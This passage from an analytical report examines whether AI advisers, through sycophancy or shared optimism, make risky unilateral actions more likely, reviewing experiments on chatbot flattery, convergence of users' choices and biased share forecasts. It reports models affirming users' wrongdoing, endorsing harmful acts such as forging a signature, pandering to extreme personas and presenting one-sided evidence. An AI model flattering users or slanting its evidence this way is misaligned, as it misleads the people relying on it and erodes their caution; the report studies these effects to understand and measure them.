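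The third experiment supports Batista and Griffiths' explanation. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. This difference did not appear when the chatbots validated or disagreed without giving facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Rathje and colleagues also found that after talking to an agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves more highly compared with the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Someone who thinks their own judgment is unusually good has less reason to treat other people's restraint as a warning. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect flattery discount it, but these participants apparently saw none.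 Both results bear on the caution margin, but the study did not ask anyone to make a decision, so the link from either result to action is a guess.

A change of three or four points is small, and no formula converts it into a change in someone's action threshold, but the model gives some idea of what a slight loss of caution would do. If four people lowered their threshold from 1 to 0.9, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 would rise from 9 to 11 per cent. In the experiments, both opponents and supporters of gun control became more extreme in their views. When anyone can act alone, greater certainty among people who would never have acted doesn't change the outcome.

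### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues studied AI systems' approval of users' actions, which is more relevant to the curse than agreement with their political opinions. They first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that these affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that they did, the models took the user's side 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature.

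Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of this approval. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

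| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

These effects are large for such brief contact with a chatbot. They held whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. They were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own lives than about an invented story. The biologist, who may have worked on gene drives for years, might be even harder to influence.

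The results are hard to apply to the curse because the approving AI was compared only with one that told people they were wrong. No group went without advice, so it is unclear how much of each gap came from approval raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. The gun control experiment did have a control group, and it found that agreement and disagreement changed how extreme people's views were by similar amounts in opposite directions.

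Cheng and colleagues left out a non-committal reply because they found that people often took one as approval. This suggests that an adviser that lists considerations without giving a verdict could still encourage someone who already wants to act. Such an adviser differs from a neutral one, which may advise firmly for or against a step.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval. The caution margin also depends on thinking about other people, since it starts from asking why nobody else has acted. Users are less likely to ask this when an adviser keeps their attention on their own reasons.

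The adviser had a stronger effect on people who considered it objective, and many participants described the approving AI as objective, fair or honest. This fits Yarhi-Milo's fear that leaders will hear their own assumptions repeated with an air of objectivity. Participants also rated the approving AI as more trustworthy and were more inclined to use it again, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight reluctance.

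### Advisers to people with power

The argument is most worrying for users whose mistakes affect many other people. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, applies it to AI systems that help armed forces select targets and plan operations. Kwik expects sycophancy to aggravate officers' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organizations trust the systems too much in the long term. The Asser Institute (2025), where Kwik works, announced the article with the example of an officer who hears that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

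Armed forces are already adopting such systems. The Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the US Department of War plans to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. An opinion article distributed by ArcaMax extends the concern to civilian life, giving the example of a public health leader who needs to know how dangerous a new pathogen is but is told what they want to hear.

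The unilateralist's curse more closely fits a case in which any one of several commanders could order a strike across a border and draw them all into a war. An officer who picks targets under orders is not in that situation. Among the commanders, the one who thinks the strike least risky decides whether it happens, and an adviser that agrees removes a reason to hesitate. Kwik's concern about overtrust also matters here. Armstrong replied to the curse that institutions often contain the damage from one person's optimism, but an organization that trusts its AI system too much may stop making the checks that contain it.

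Kwik recommends training users to recognize sycophancy, because changes to the AI system alone will not remove it. The simulations with warned users support this in part, since warnings reduced false certainty without eliminating it. Powerful people had flatterers long before AI. Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to subordinates who agree with everything their superiors say, and mention King Lear as a victim of flattery. A sycophantic chatbot may change little for a leader whose staff already behave that way, but it would do more harm if it replaced the one colleague willing to object.

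The argument is weakest where it extends the experimental results to people who can act for everyone. Kwik's claims are theoretical, and no experiment put participants in that position. Participants guessed a rule about numbers, rated their opinions on gun control, or said whether they would apologize to someone. None of them belonged to a group in which any member could take the same step, so they had no reason to ask what the others' restraint implied. Real responsibility might weaken the effects, because a government considering sulfate aerosols would also hear from scientists and allies who disagree with it. But the government would choose how much to listen to them, and an adviser that kept supplying reasons to go ahead could make them easier to ignore.

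## The view that a shared adviser pulls judgments together

A flattering answer can still contain something the user didn't know. Suppose the twenty nations all ask the same AI system about sulfate aerosols. The most hopeful government gets a warm reply that praises its research, lists the benefits of cooling and mentions that the particles might weaken the monsoon. The most doubtful one gets an equally warm reply that praises its caution and mentions how many deaths a cooler decade might prevent. Most of each reply is what the government wants to hear, but the two replies share some facts, and each includes an objection that the government might never have found on its own.

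In the model, a flattering adviser still reduces the scatter, compared with no adviser, as long as s is below 1, meaning that part of its answer is the same for everyone. The people furthest from the common answer, including the person with the highest estimate, also move the most towards it.

The main evidence for this view is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. It recorded choices as well as opinions and compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who consulted nothing.

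### The experiment with thirty decisions

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. Enke and colleagues had assembled the set for earlier research, mostly from suggestions by leading behavioural economists. The tasks included choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and dividing $1,000 between a savings account and shares. Most of the decisions could affect a small real payment.

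Participants read about each task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to a more sycophantic one, and everyone did all three over the session. The chats lasted up to four minutes and opened with a ready-made message stating the participant's leaning, which they could edit. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but the more sycophantic one was also instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

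To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the options. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which ones came up in each of 10,019 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 58.7 points and 77 per cent. Human raters checked a sample and agreed with Claude's marks 79 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

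Both sides contributed about equally to the narrowing described earlier. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned towards the lower option by 0.103. Together, these changes reduced the original gap of 1.028 by 0.216, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged (−0.033).

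Two of the published conversations illustrate the difference. In this task, three strangers with $3 each decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by a fifth before they share it equally. One participant told the ordinary chatbot that they leaned towards giving little. The chatbot replied sympathetically, but it also calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver while making the group richer, and that everyone would end up with $3.60 if they all gave everything. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot about past disappointments with other people's generosity. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide" and offered no counterargument, and the participant gave nothing.

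Across the tasks, the gap narrowed less when the chatbot's arguments were more one-sided, by about 0.011 standard deviations for each additional percentage point of supporting arguments. Extending this trend suggests that an adviser would stop bringing people together once about 80 per cent of its arguments were supportive. The balance of arguments predicted the change in the gap better than how often the chatbot agreed with people, and flattery predicted it least well. The gap was also smaller after conversations that contained more checkable facts. These results are consistent with Batista and Griffiths' finding that the choice of evidence matters more than a warm tone, but the comparisons between conversations are only correlations.

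Few experts expected the result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 84.7 per cent correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two groups apart. Only 2.4 per cent predicted both that it would bring people together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that drawing attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism.

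### Choices about risk and forecasts

The 0.216 figure may overstate how much people's judgments converged. Three of the thirty tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who would have cooperated anyway can only change by refusing, so anything that makes such choices less predictable narrows the gap, even if it teaches people nothing. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these three choices with how certain people were about the better option, the gap shrank by 0.137 rather than 0.216. On the same rough assumptions as before, the chance that one of four people takes the harmful step would then be about 0.40, compared with 0.35 using the original figure and 0.50 without advice.

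The table uses this second measure. The categories overlap, and the confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Type of task | Gap without a chat | Change with the ordinary chatbot (95% interval) | Change with the more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.92 | −0.137 (−0.21 to −0.06) | −0.004 |
| With a correct answer | 0.73 | −0.181 (−0.34 to −0.02) | −0.037 |
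| Financial | 0.98 | −0.150 (−0.32 to +0.02) | −0.122 |
| Involving risk | 0.81 | −0.086 (−0.23 to +0.06) | +0.049 |
| Moral | 0.91 | −0.070 (−0.21 to +0.07) | +0.077 |
| Strategic | 0.64 | −0.119 (−0.34 to +0.10) | −0.094 |

The evidence is weak for decisions about risk, which seem closest to the unilateralist's curse. The gap shrank by 0.086 in these decisions, but the true effect could be zero or a slight widening. It could also be as large as in the other tasks, since the difference between risky and other tasks was not statistically significant. In the four-person model, a reduction of 0.086 would only lower the chance that someone acts from 0.50 to about 0.43.

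However, these tasks differ from the model of the curse, in which people's judgments differ only because of their errors. In one task, people gave the smallest sum they would accept for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $3. Someone who dislikes gambling can reasonably ask for less than someone who enjoys it, and good advice needn't bring their answers closer together. Weak convergence on lottery tickets could therefore mean that the chatbot's advice allowed for people's different tastes.

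Forecasts come closer to the curse, because everyone is trying to estimate the same thing. One of the two forecasting tasks belongs to the group with correct answers, where the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Accuracy matters for the curse because people can converge on a wrong answer too. But the task was mostly arithmetic, and nobody has a formula for what a gene drive will do to a food web. Participants were told that a company's earnings had risen by $25,000 to $75,000, and that the next change would be 20 per cent of the previous rise plus 80 per cent of a market trend of $5,000. A chatbot can calculate the answer, $84,000. Among tasks with correct answers, the gap was much smaller in conversations where the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right one.

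The other forecasting task asked what $100 invested in American shares would be worth in three years, which nobody could calculate. It was one of the financial tasks, across which the gap shrank by 0.150, a change just short of conventional statistical significance. Neither forecasting task showed significant divergence, and of all thirty tasks, only the one about the price of two bags of coffee came close. The estimates for 25 tasks pointed towards convergence.

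### How users might allow for flattery

People moved away from their leaning even though most of what they read supported it, which is puzzling. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments carried extra weight, although a monsoon warning might count for more with the hopeful government than another benefit it already knew about. They also found no evidence that praise made people more receptive to criticism. People who chatted for longer, or whose chatbot asked more questions, did not converge more, which they might have done if the chat had simply given them a reason to think again.

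Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect flattery and subtract it, as in the appendix model mentioned earlier. In that model, two users start with different estimates of the same quantity, one above zero and one below. The distance between them is G. The adviser has evidence of its own, e, which is right on average. It loses by misreporting e, but gains by moving its answer in the direction the user leans. The best compromise shifts the answer by a fixed amount, b, so the two users read

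e + b and e − b.

Neither user can observe b, but both know from experience roughly how large it tends to be. If they expect b₀, the optimist subtracts b₀ from the answer and the pessimist adds it. Each then averages the corrected answer with their own estimate, giving the answer a weight of

w = (variance of the user's own belief) / (that variance + variance of the error in e + variance of b).

People therefore listen more when they are unsure of themselves, and less when the adviser's evidence is poor or its flattery is unpredictable. The gap between the two users changes by

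w × [2(b − b₀) − G].

If the adviser flatters as much as people expect, b − b₀ is zero and the gap shrinks by w × G, however large b is. Suppose the biologist values a mosquito release at +1 and the ecologist values it at −1. The adviser's evidence supports a value of −0.4, but it shifts each answer by 0.5 toward the view of the person asking. The biologist reads +0.1 and the ecologist reads −0.9. Both expect the shift and correct for it, which gives them −0.4. If each gives that figure a weight of 0.5, their estimates become +0.3 and −0.7, and the gap falls from 2 to 1.

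Naive users expect too little flattery. If the biologist and the ecologist expect none, their estimates become +0.55 and −0.95, and the gap shrinks only to 1.5. A biologist with a caution margin of 0.5 would then act, but would not act after correcting for flattery, because the corrected estimate is only +0.3.

An adviser that becomes more sycophantic than its users expect has the same effect. The gap widens only when the unexpected part of the flattery is more than half the original gap. If participants in the experiment expected exactly as much flattery as the ordinary chatbot gave, the formula implies a weight of about 0.21. The more sycophantic chatbot would then have exceeded their expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.51 needed to cancel the convergence.

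A weight of 0.21 is well below the 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general. Differences in taste may explain part of the gap, because many of the thirty tasks had no answer that people should agree on.

The results fit the model but don't establish that people discount flattery. Under the same formula, users who expect no slant at all also move closer together, as long as the adviser's slant is less than half the gap between them. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much slant they expected. Their best indirect evidence for discounting is that people who often use AI converged more than people who rarely do. However, participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments regarded agreeable chatbots as unbiased. If people discount flattery, a steady and familiar level of it does little harm, however high, but if the slant is merely too small to matter, every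 increase makes the advice less useful.

Discounting is also easier in the model, where a user who knows that the adviser adds 0.5 can subtract it, than in a conversation. Someone who reads three arguments for a release and one against it has to guess what the adviser left out, and many of the warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations failed at this. The adviser in the model also contributes real evidence. When the adviser instead draws its evidence from the user's own hypothesis, as Batista and Griffiths assume, people become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

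### Evidence from political opinions and conspiracy theories

Some evidence from persuasion research suggests that facts from a chatbot can sway even people with unusual beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of 903 people, compared a control group with people who talked to an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversation lowered belief by about 8 points among people who had given little thought to whether they might be wrong and by about 12 among those who had given it more, although the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. These conversations were designed to treat conspiracy beliefs, and an ordinary chatbot may not challenge its users so readily.

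People can change their minds even if they don't start out doubting themselves. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants who argued for their own side of a political issue with an AI partner shifted 0.43 standard deviations further towards the opposite view than participants who did a comparable task without an AI. They also shifted more than participants who argued for the other side. Arguing for one's own side resembles what an enthusiast does when presenting a plan to a chatbot.

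In the spring of 2026, John Burn-Murdoch, a journalist at the *Financial Times*, made the broader claim that social media pushes people towards the political extremes, while chatbots will "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" and towards the views of experts, according to UnHerd (2026). MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that his analysis drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and that all the major models give information close to mainstream opinion. UnHerd's article is hostile and calls the method "at best, questionable".

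A Swedish study found a similar pattern in what chatbots write. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues. Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Governments that consulted any of the other five might therefore read similar things, while a government that chose Grok might not. The study measured only the texts, not their effect on readers.

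*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured participants' opinions, and its results are the most serious challenge to the view that a shared adviser pulls judgments together. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models or talked about travel instead. The 65 proposals included new nuclear plants and a monthly cash grant of $1,000 for every adult. All came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after.

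The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, while conversations about travel did not. This suggests that people were responding to reasons and facts much as they do in a well-run discussion. The six models also had very similar effects, so people who use rival chatbots may have something close to a shared adviser.

But their opinions did not come closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 for proposals on American politics and by 0.10 for proposals on AI, whereas in the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also fell in the polls but not after the chats. The conversations might not have caused the increase in spread, since the difference from the control group was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but there is no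 sign of the narrowing that the view predicts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than fellow citizens who disagree, but they did not test this.

The results of the two experiments can both be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the averages of two groups, which can move closer together while individuals within each group spread out, for example if most optimists become more doubtful and a few become surer. Hewitt and colleagues measured the standard deviation across all participants, which is closer to what this report calls scatter. The experiments also covered different topics. A participant who is wrong about a tax bill can learn the answer in three minutes, but a disagreement about cash grants is partly about values, which facts can't settle.

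People can seem more moderate without moving closer to agreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked to chatbots that appeared to belong to their own political side or the other one. A chatbot from the other side that agreed with them made people warmer towards their opponents, and one from their own side that disagreed made them cooler towards their allies. Hostility between the parties fell in both cases, but people's own positions hardly changed. Two governments could likewise come to think better of each other and still disagree as much about whether to release the aerosols.

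A chatbot's advice may also change nothing on average. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people gave about the same amount to charity after advice from an AI system, advice from another person or no advice at all. The human advisers recommended £35.90 on average and the AI system £36.70. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because they came from the same population, while the AI system came to resemble them by adapting to each user's perspective during the conversation. Generous and stingy people could still have moved closer together without changing the average, but an adviser that adapts to each user gives users less advice in common.

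### Extreme users and subjects tied to identity

The argument for a shared adviser assumes that users with different views receive overlapping facts. *AI Pandering* tested this assumption using personas, invented users with various political opinions. In 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the persona's initial view. It recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, and the chatbot sometimes encouraged them to take real-world action. The study included no real users, so it doesn't show how they would have reacted. But if chatbots treat real people similarly, the person with the most extreme estimate gets the least of the common information that was supposed to pull their estimate towards everyone else's.

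Behaviour on a real platform is consistent with this. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on one site before and after the release of ChatGPT. The tone became more civil even as liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. Comments written with AI assistance tended to affirm whatever they were replying to. These results may not apply to AI advisers, because people who ask a chatbot to write a comment want help with an argument, not advice on a decision.

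Conlon and Schwardmann say sycophancy may have stronger effects on topics tied to people's identity, and cite Rathje and colleagues' work on politics and Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts as signs of this. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the typical model in their survey of 102 others, so an unusually restrained system does not explain the convergence. The type of decision might explain it, since few people are emotionally attached to their first guess about a lottery ticket, and most participants had never seen these problems before.

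Some of the people who could take a harmful step on their own are in a similar position, such as an official who has to judge an unfamiliar proposal within a week. The biologist who has spent twenty years developing gene drives is in a different position, with a reputation and perhaps a sense of purpose invested in the answer, and has already heard most of the objections. To change the biologist's judgment, a shared adviser would have to supply something new, and the biologist would have to be willing to give it weight.

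## The view that a shared adviser makes everyone more optimistic

An adviser that flatters nobody can still underestimate the danger of releasing the mosquitoes. In the earlier model, such a shared error could cancel the whole benefit of neutral advice, even though the advice brought people's estimates closer together. The advice encourages the most optimistic person to act, even though they never told the adviser what they hoped to hear. It also weakens the doubts of people who might have argued against the release.

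Most of the evidence for this view comes from share prices, because researchers can easily collect forecasts of them and later see which were too high.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. They saw a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company whose shares had soared with demand for AI, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

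The two groups' first forecasts were similar. The ChatGPT users then raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while the people in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' proved more accurate. Prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after a discussion.

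Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past rise in Nvidia's share price, and that its detailed answers impressed the executives who used it. Executives who talked to each other heard other views and didn't want to look naive. These groups did roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend as collective deliberation, and it made them more cautious.

Because the assignment was random, the $7.31 difference is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT led to higher forecasts than talking to colleagues did. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because it comes from one stock over one month. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the same $5.11 increase would have looked like good judgment. The version of ChatGPT used in the study had no live market data, and newer models have since replaced it. Decimals are a doubtful measure of confidence, because an executive may have copied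 a precise figure from the screen. No group reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it is unclear how much of either change came from taking a second look.

The experiment also cannot distinguish shared optimism from flattery. Executives looking at a steeply rising chart were probably hopeful already, and a chatbot that agreed with them would have raised the average forecast too.

### Optimism when there is no user to please

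In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed share and asked it to predict the share's return the next month. They did this for 500 combinations of share and month between 1926 and 2023. Each request started a new session and expressed no opinion for the model to agree with.

The average forecast was 2.0 per cent a month. The shares had returned 1.38 per cent a month in the data given to the model, and they then returned 1.12 per cent. The gap between forecast and outcome could be due to chance in this sample (p = 0.11), because monthly returns vary so much, but it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 requests. Fewer than 1 per cent of the forecasts were negative.

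GPT-4o's forecasts were too high on average, but they underestimated how often a share would do extremely well. When Chen and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, the model's ranges contained it only 69 per cent of the time, and most of the misses were returns above the top of the range. Its forecasts were also lower when the prompt included a chart of prices instead of returns.

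Part of the problem was trend-following. In another test, the model ranked ten shares by how well they would do the following week. It gave the latest week's return more than ten times the weight of the week before, while people in a forecasting contest gave it about three times as much. This made the model's rankings worse, because real weekly returns tended to reverse. A trend-follower is optimistic about Nvidia after a good year but would be pessimistic about a share that had been falling. The direction of the shared error therefore depends on recent events, and such an adviser might encourage everyone to repeat a step that had gone well a few times by luck.

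Asking another company's model would not have helped much. Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the direction of the whole American market had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's, and the models followed trends to a similar degree.

### Missing news about Chinese companies

An adviser can also be too optimistic because its information leaves out bad news. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share prices and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of about an eighth of the average share price. Its errors were also 12 per cent larger for prices and 68 per cent larger for earnings.

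The average company in the sample had appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese media and fewer than two in the American media, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had learned too little from the Chinese coverage, so they added summaries of the Chinese articles to both models' instructions. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. The models' forecasts also did not differ significantly for American companies, which were probably well covered in both models' training data, or for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which could not have been covered in either's.

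ChatGPT was not optimistic about the invented companies, which suggests that its optimism elsewhere did not come from a general tendency to be cheerful. It was also slightly more pessimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose good news had appeared almost only in China. By the same logic, an adviser trained mostly on foreign sources would give all its users too rosy a picture of an earlier mosquito release if only local newspapers had reported the problems, and too gloomy a picture if only local newspapers had reported its success. Cao and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the direction of such an error without knowing what is missing from the training data.

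Newer tools reduce this problem without removing it. Letting both models search the web cut the difference in price forecasts by 78 per cent. Replacing ChatGPT 4.1 with the small reasoning model ChatGPT-5 nano, without web search, cut it by about a third.

A developer can correct shared errors for everybody at once, which is an advantage over errors that differ between users. Warnings in the instructions achieved little in Chen and colleagues' tests, and the best one reduced trend-following by about 30 per cent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had more success with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), which corrected the same bias on new data. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a way to raise or lower a model's optimism by adjusting an internal feature associated with positive sentiment. But the developer must first know that the answers are too high, and by how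 much. The developer can learn this from share prices within a month, but a gene drive may take years to show its effects, and by then it may be impossible to recall.

### Newer models and other subjects

Three models whose answers Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected between February and November 2026 also favoured buying. Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily recommendations on 24 large American shares, mostly in technology. On 189 occasions all three recommended either buying or selling the same share, and about 96 per cent of the time all three said to buy. Their errors had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.96. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

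3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03.

A person who consulted all three therefore learned little more than a person who consulted one. The majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, but would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time if the advisers had been just as accurate and had erred independently.

These figures exaggerate how alike the models are. Zhang didn't count recommendations to hold a share, so the 189 occasions leave out every case where any of the models recommended holding. More than a quarter of all DeepSeek's calls were to sell, compared with 2 per cent of Claude's. Recommending a purchase also isn't a mistake in itself, since these shares rose more often than they fell. But in calm markets, when 53 per cent of the price changes were rises, Claude's calls were right only 48 per cent of the time, even though nearly all of them were to buy. Twenty governments that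 each consulted a different company's model might similarly mistake nearly identical advice for twenty separate opinions.

Evidence on subjects other than shares is thinner. The score used in the largest test doesn't measure optimism, though the results appear to show that optimism is widespread. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits, public policy and other matters. They asked each model for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. The two should add up to 100 per cent. The researchers called a model optimistic if the total was higher and pessimistic if it was lower. By this measure 14 of the 16 were optimistic, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic.

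The sum stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped, so it can't show which outcome a model rated as more likely. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing an exam and a 20 per cent chance of failing, and this hopeful answer counts as pessimistic because the sum is only 92. Cho and Koshiyama report the two averages separately for six models. Only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash 3 rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones, by less than three percentage points. The other four, including GPT-5.4, rated bad outcomes as more likely. These averages also can't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no true outcomes.

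*Unstable Intelligence*, an article in the *Rutgers Business Review*, comes closer to the biologist's situation. It tested whether ChatGPT could predict if research had supported a hypothesis. GPT-5 mini, the latest version tested, was right about 80 per cent of the time. But in 2024 ChatGPT was right about only 13.6 per cent of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. A system that nearly always predicted support would get scores like these if the research had supported most of the hypotheses. The biologist's belief that the release is safe is also a hypothesis, and such a system would tend to endorse it whoever asked.

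Even so, optimism about outcomes doesn't always favour acting. The value of releasing sulfate aerosols, for example, is the difference between the world with them and the world without them. An adviser that is optimistic about everything may also predict that the climate will turn out well if nobody intervenes, which is a reason to wait. Shared optimism makes a harmful step more likely only if the adviser is more optimistic about taking the step than about not taking it, and none of these studies compared the two.

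### Telling shared optimism from sycophancy

A researcher can distinguish sycophancy from shared optimism by asking an adviser the same question three times, once as an optimist, once as a pessimist and once without stating a view. Sycophancy makes the answers differ, while shared optimism makes all three more optimistic.

Suppose a step is worth −1. The optimist tells the adviser it is worth 0, and the pessimist says it is worth −2. The table shows how four advisers might answer under the earlier model, where s measures how far an adviser echoes the user's error and c is the shared error.

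| Adviser | Answer to the optimist | Answer to the pessimist | Answer with no stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and neutral (s = 0, c = 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sycophantic (s = 0.5, c = 0) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Too optimistic (s = 0, c = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (s = 0.5, c = 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

To find s, the researcher divides the difference between the first two answers by the difference between the users' stated opinions. In the last row, this gives 1 / 2 = 0.5. To find c, the researcher subtracts the true value from the answer with no stated view, which gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

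The third question also helps detect an adviser that agrees only with optimists. It might answer 0 to the optimist but −1 to both the pessimist and the person with no view. The average of its answers to the optimist and the pessimist would then be −0.5, which looks like shared optimism even though the adviser is accurate with everyone except optimists.

Unlike measuring sycophancy this way, measuring shared optimism requires knowing the right answer. The test therefore works best on questions whose answers will become known, such as next month's share prices or the result of a trial already under way. For a gene drive that nobody has released, a researcher could show that the biologist and the ecologist get the same answer, but not that the answer is too optimistic.

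The researcher also has to repeat each question to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, as *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) does. Changing one answer about a household's tolerance for risk moved the share of savings that models recommended putting into stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, while asking an identical question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The users in the test should also state their opinions without giving reasons or claiming expertise, because an adviser that takes an experienced biologist's judgment into account may be treating it as evidence rather than flattering the biologist.

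Existing studies include only parts of this test. Chen and colleagues asked the question without stating a view, which rules out flattery as the cause of the high forecasts but doesn't show how much an enthusiastic investor would have raised them. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' investment ratings agreed more with a human analyst's when the text included the analyst's rating, but that opinion was not the user's. Cho and Koshiyama say they ruled out sycophancy because the answers hardly changed when a scenario concerned "you" or "your friend" instead of "a person", but none of these versions told the model what the user believed.

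Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment contains a rough version of the test, using real people's choices instead of the adviser's answers. Their ordinary chatbot moved the two groups towards each other by about the same amount, so it hardly changed the average. But that average covers thirty tasks in which the higher option meant different things, such as giving more money to a stranger or buying more shares, so it could hide a push towards buying shares.

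## Whether personalization makes one model advise different people differently

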